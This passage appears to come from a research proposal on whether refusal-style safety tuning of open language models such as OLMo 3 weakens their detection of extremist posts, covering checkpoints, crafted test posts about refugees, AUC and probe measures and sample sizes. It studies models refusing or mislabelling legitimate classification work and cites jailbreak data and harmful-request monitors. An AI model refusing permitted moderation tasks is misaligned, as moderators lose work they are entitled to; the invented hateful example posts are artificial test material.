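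*Puro-2B* (2026) names WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot as the safety sources in a training mixture drawn from Tülu 3. Together they supply 10% of the text that the model learns to write. Researchers would remove all three from the mixture to train the starting checkpoint, then select requests for hateful or extremist writing from such sources to train the refusal version.

Researchers should also search the remaining data for classification tasks. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's instruction-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. A similar search would show whether the starting model had already been trained to label hate speech or extremism.

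Several open model families publish checkpoints from successive training stages. Most include supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies and a form of preference optimisation called DPO. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists many of these checkpoints, which could be downloaded without special permission in September and October 2026. Laubrock's study adds Apertus 1.5.

| Family | Parameters | Published stages |
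|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 3 (on Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion | Base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final |
| Zephyr (on Mistral) | 7 billion | Base, SFT, DPO |

OLMo 3 is a good first choice for these experiments. In *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement of the model family, the research institute Ai2 promises full traceability back to the training data. The technical report, also titled *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the 32-billion-parameter base model as the best fully open model of its size. Capability matters because a model that can't detect extremism before safety tuning has little ability to lose.

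Comparing the published stages would be a quick preliminary test, but it would not isolate safety tuning, because each stage also teaches many other things and a later stage may even be less safe. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tested OLMo 3 on harmful role-play requests and found that it gave harmful replies 39.3% of the time after SFT and 70.0% after DPO. Stage labels can also misdescribe how a model was trained. *Coopshift* (2026) sorts 21 checkpoints into "base", "SFT" and "aligned", but one of the aligned models is DeepSeekMath, whose final training was for mathematics. The base model it lists for the SmolLM2 family isn't the exact checkpoint that the SFT version came from.

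One published pair of models comes closer to a before-and-after test. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with RealSafe-R1-7B, which had safety training on about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 openly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. Anyone with a set of extremist texts could test both models now. Explaining any difference between them would still require a neutral version, but the comparison would show how much detection can change after a larger amount of safety training.

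Smaller models may not help much. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five fully open models in November 2026, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. All are base models, so researchers would have to do the instruction tuning themselves before they could begin.

### Texts that separate tone from ideology

The test texts need to vary toxicity and extremism separately, or a model could score well by treating toxic posts as extremist. The four invented examples below cover the same topic and are each 19 to 22 words long.

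| | Extremist | Not extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | "Refugees are filth, and our people won't survive in this town unless we force every single one of them out." | "The filthy idiots on our council took the money and still haven't put any heating in the refugees' flats." |
| Not toxic | "The refugees deserve a good life, but our people won't survive in this town unless we send every one of them away." | "The council should send fewer refugees to this town next year, because the school and the surgery have no room left." |

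All four posts mention refugees, so a model can't infer the label from the topic alone. The polite post about the council argues for less immigration without claiming that anyone's survival depends on expelling a group, so it is a harder test than a remark about the weather.

The most revealing comparison is between a polite extremist post and a rude complaint about the council. A model that relies on tone will rank the complaint as more extremist, and over many such pairs its AUC will fall below 0.5. Comparing polite extremist posts with polite ordinary ones removes tone as a cue, so a model has to use something else to tell them apart.

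The profanity study by Ye and colleagues shows why this crossing matters. They sorted sentences from HateCheck, a test for hate-speech classifiers, by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. Hiding the swear words made every model worse at recognising profane hate but much better at recognising profane but harmless sentences as harmless, often with almost no errors. Adding a swear word to the end of a clean, harmless sentence greatly reduced accuracy, especially in the larger models. Adding one to a clean but hateful sentence made little difference to the language models.

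The guardrail Llama Guard 3 was the least affected by these changes, and Ye and colleagues think its safety training is probably responsible. Their comparison is better controlled than most because they also tested a Llama 3.1 chat model of the same size. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes Llama Guard as the pretrained Llama 3.1 with further training to classify content, so the two models share their pretraining. But Llama Guard learned to label harmful text, while the chat model learned to hold conversations, so the result supports adding classification examples more than it supports training on refusals.

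Ye and colleagues published their study without peer review, and their table of sorting rules seems to have some rows in the wrong order, since it places sentences marked as hateful in a harmless group. Hiding a swear word can also remove the hostility. A test of extremism detection would be safer if people rewrote whole posts and other people checked that each rewrite changed the tone but kept the view.

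The non-extremist texts should include news reports and counter-speech (replies that oppose extremism), because these can repeat toxic words without endorsing them. For example, a news report might quote a leaflet that calls refugees filth. Extremists also quote the news, so some of the extremist texts should too. Otherwise, a model could learn to treat quotation marks as a sign that a text is not extremist.

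The set should cover several ideologies, such as white supremacism, jihadism and the misogyny of incel forums, and include all four combinations of tone and ideology for each. Some posts should use coded language, and each of these should appear once alone and once with other posts from the same forum, to test whether context helps.

Another risk with public test sets is that a model may have been trained on them. Laubrock avoided this by using chat messages that students wrote for the study, but he couldn't share them with other researchers. With a fully open model, researchers can instead search the training data for their test texts.

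### Experts and their disagreements

Specialists in each ideology should label the texts without knowing which ones were rewritten. The specialists and the models should use the same written definition of extremism. Berger's would suit the question because it clearly covers polite demands for expulsion.

At least three specialists should judge each text. The researchers should publish every vote and report agreement separately for polite and toxic texts, since people probably disagree more about the polite ones. Showing the specialists some context may help, as it seems to have done in de Kock and colleagues' study.

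Wrong labels make a real loss look smaller. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, and the classes are of equal size, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Suppose refusal training lowers the true AUC from 0.93 to 0.88. With 10% of the labels wrong, the researchers would measure a drop of 4 points instead of 5, from 0.844 to 0.804. With 20% wrong, they would measure a drop of 3 points. If the labels for polite texts are less reliable, the experiment will be least sensitive to damage on those texts, where people worry about it most. The researchers could repeat the analysis on texts with a unanimous label, although those are probably also easier to classify.

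### Measuring judgement, threshold and refusal

For each text, the researchers ask whether it is extremist and record how strongly the model leans towards "yes":

s = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The AUC, the experiment's main measure, is calculated from these scores. Details of the prompt can affect them. Laubrock added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer and asked every question with the options in both orders. Using both orders was necessary for OLMo 2's base model, which attributed 89% of the chat messages to an AI with one order and none with the other.

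The researchers should also report the total P(yes) + P(no) for every version, because an AUC based on very small probabilities shows which way the model leans, but the model might never give a moderator that answer. Laubrock left conditions out of his main comparisons when this total was below 30%, since most of the probability was then on other outputs. In a refusal version, the most likely output may well be an apology.

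A d′ calculated from the yes-or-no answers shows how well the model separates texts in practice. The formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC) converts the AUC to the same scale, and the two values should agree if the scores of both classes have equal spread. A large gap between them is a reason not to rely on either d′ alone.

The clearest figures for testing whether the threshold has moved are each version's recall and false-alarm rate at the point where "yes" becomes more likely than "no". The researchers should then adjust each version's threshold until it flags 5% of the ordinary texts, and compare recall again. If the refusal version finds fewer extremist texts at its original threshold but just as many when both versions flag 5% of ordinary texts, its threshold has moved.

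A separate test should measure refusals by letting the model reply freely in its normal chat format. The refusal rate for each combination of tone and ideology would show whether the model declines to label mostly extremist texts or mostly rude ones. The label probabilities for the refused texts would show what the model would probably have answered.

The researchers should also confirm that refusal training made the model produce less toxic text, since additional safety tuning has sometimes had the opposite effect. They should test general abilities, such as reading comprehension, in every version of the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* includes examples of fine-tuned models whose replies had become incoherent, which made judgements of their safety unreliable. An incoherent model would label extremist posts badly for reasons unrelated to toxic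 content.

### Reading the model's internal states

If a version's answers get worse, a probe trained on its internal states, or activations, can help to show where the problem lies. For a text with activations h, a common type of probe calculates

P(extremist) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the answers' AUC falls but the probe's doesn't, the activations still contain information that separates the texts, and the answers no longer use it well. If both fall, refusal training may have weakened the information itself.

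A high probe score may reflect ordinary differences in vocabulary. On Laubrock's short chats, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while a classifier that only counted words reached 1.73. Researchers should train a word-counting classifier on the same texts and check whether the probe does better.

Probes can also fail on new kinds of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper text to chat messages, several of them ranked the messages in the wrong order, with a median d′ of about −0.5 for the Gemma and Qwen models. Researchers should therefore train a probe for extremism on some ideologies and test it on a different one. They should also train it on toxic posts and test it on polite ones. If the probe succeeds only on the kind of text it was trained on, it has probably learned a cue specific to that text.

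The researchers must also decide where in the prompt to read the activations. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm mainly at the end of the user's request and refusal mainly at the end of the whole prompt. A probe that reads a refusal version at the final position could succeed just by detecting that the model is about to refuse.

Researchers should train a new probe for each version of the model as well as reusing the original's, because an old probe may fail only because tuning has rearranged the activations. Laubrock reused probes between base models and their finished chat versions. Where the probes read the text itself, d′ fell by at most 0.15, averaged across models. At the final position, where the answer forms, it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers. New probes could still decode the information there, though in several models less well than before.

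Even a probe that passes all these tests may have little practical use. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on 15 models. At the same false-alarm rate, the probes worked no better than counting the model's own refusals as alarms. However, the comparison used requests for help, and refusals would be a poor alarm for extremist posts if a model also refuses harmless posts that contain insults.

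### What each result would mean

The table gives the main patterns that the experiment could produce.

| Result | Most likely explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| AUC falls in the refusal and mixed versions but holds in the neutral one | Refusal training causes a real loss of detection | Whether a new probe also does worse |
| AUC holds, while recall and false alarms both fall | The threshold has risen | Whether recall is equal at 5% false alarms |
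| AUC and the threshold hold, but refusals rise | The model can still judge the texts but gives fewer labels | Which labels the probabilities favour for refused texts |
| The neutral version loses as much as the refusal version | Further training causes general forgetting | Whether other abilities fall too |
| AUC falls only for polite extremist texts | The model relies more on toxic wording | Whether it flags more rude but ordinary texts |
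| Context restores the score | The model lacked knowledge or cues | Whether the original version gains as much from context |

If AUC falls in the refusal version but holds in the mixed one, refusal training causes a real loss, and developers can prevent it by including examples of legitimate classification. A refusal version might also show several effects at the same time. It could become somewhat worse at telling extremist from non-extremist texts when they are polite, raise its threshold for labelling any text extremist, and refuse the most toxic posts, and recall would combine all three effects in one number.

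If the original and refusal versions both miss a coded post, but both get it right when given ten posts from the forum, they lacked knowledge or cues from the start. If only the refusal version needs the context, refusal training has probably made the coded meaning harder for the model to retrieve. Examples in the prompt may not close the gap. In Laubrock's study, sixteen labelled texts improved most models' judgements of who wrote a text, but the finished chat models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

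The researchers need to decide before the experiment what counts as a fall in AUC. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AUC held steady, since a small test might miss a real loss. They could set a limit, such as 0.02, and conclude that AUC held steady only if the confidence interval excludes a larger fall. A small pilot would help them choose workable limits. Fafuła planned to count predictions with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less, but at most 0.2% of any version's predictions were that low. He raised the limit to 0.60 after seeing the data, so he had to present that result as exploratory.

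### How many texts, models and seeds

Accuracy gives a rough idea of the number of texts needed. Suppose the researchers want to detect a gap as large as the one between the restricted and unrestricted models on hate speech, 69.0% against 64.1%. They use a two-sided test at the 5% level and want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). If each model labels its own separate set of texts, the number per model is

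n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.2139 + 0.2301) / 0.0024 ≈ 1,450

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. A test with 300 texts per model would miss a gap of this size about three times in four.

The four versions can all label the same texts, which usually reduces the number. Only texts that one version gets right and the other gets wrong then count as evidence of a difference. If D is their share of all the texts and δ is the gap in accuracy, the number needed is about

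n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²)]² / δ²

| Texts that only one version gets right | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 325 |
| 15% | 490 |
| 30% | 980 |
| 45% | 1,470 |

Copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure could be near the top of the table. If the copies' errors were unrelated, about 45% of the texts would fall into this group, and testing them on the same texts would save nothing.

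These numbers apply to one overall comparison. To show that refusal training harms detection of polite extremism more than detection of toxic extremism, by the same 4.9 points, the researchers would need about four times as many texts, because each change would be estimated from half the texts and the difference between them would include the uncertainty of both. The texts must also be independent. Four rewrites of one post share a topic and much of their wording, so the analysis should treat them as a group.

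More texts can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose chance differences between runs shift a version's accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per version, the gap between two versions has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, even if each is tested on a million texts. A gap of 4.9 points could then easily be due to chance. With five runs per version, that standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points.

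Such differences do occur. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) shows that harmfulness scores varied across five models fine-tuned in the same way. In Laubrock's study, the three runs with random labels had thresholds (c) from −1.10 to 2.33, so one run tended to label texts AI-written and another tended strongly to label them human.

Running one model more times does not show how other models would behave. Laubrock based his main test on the average change in each of six model families, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean fall in d′ ran from 0.11 to 0.56. Much of that uncertainty comes from differences between the families, so labelling more texts would narrow the interval only a little. Fafuła similarly treated his 21,600 predictions about shares as evidence from 18 independent weeks, because repeating a question about the same week makes the answer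 more precise without adding another week.

An experiment that starts from OLMo 3 alone could show that refusal training damages detection in OLMo 3. To support a claim about language models in general, researchers would have to repeat it with several families, such as Apertus and Tülu 3, with 50 training runs for each family.
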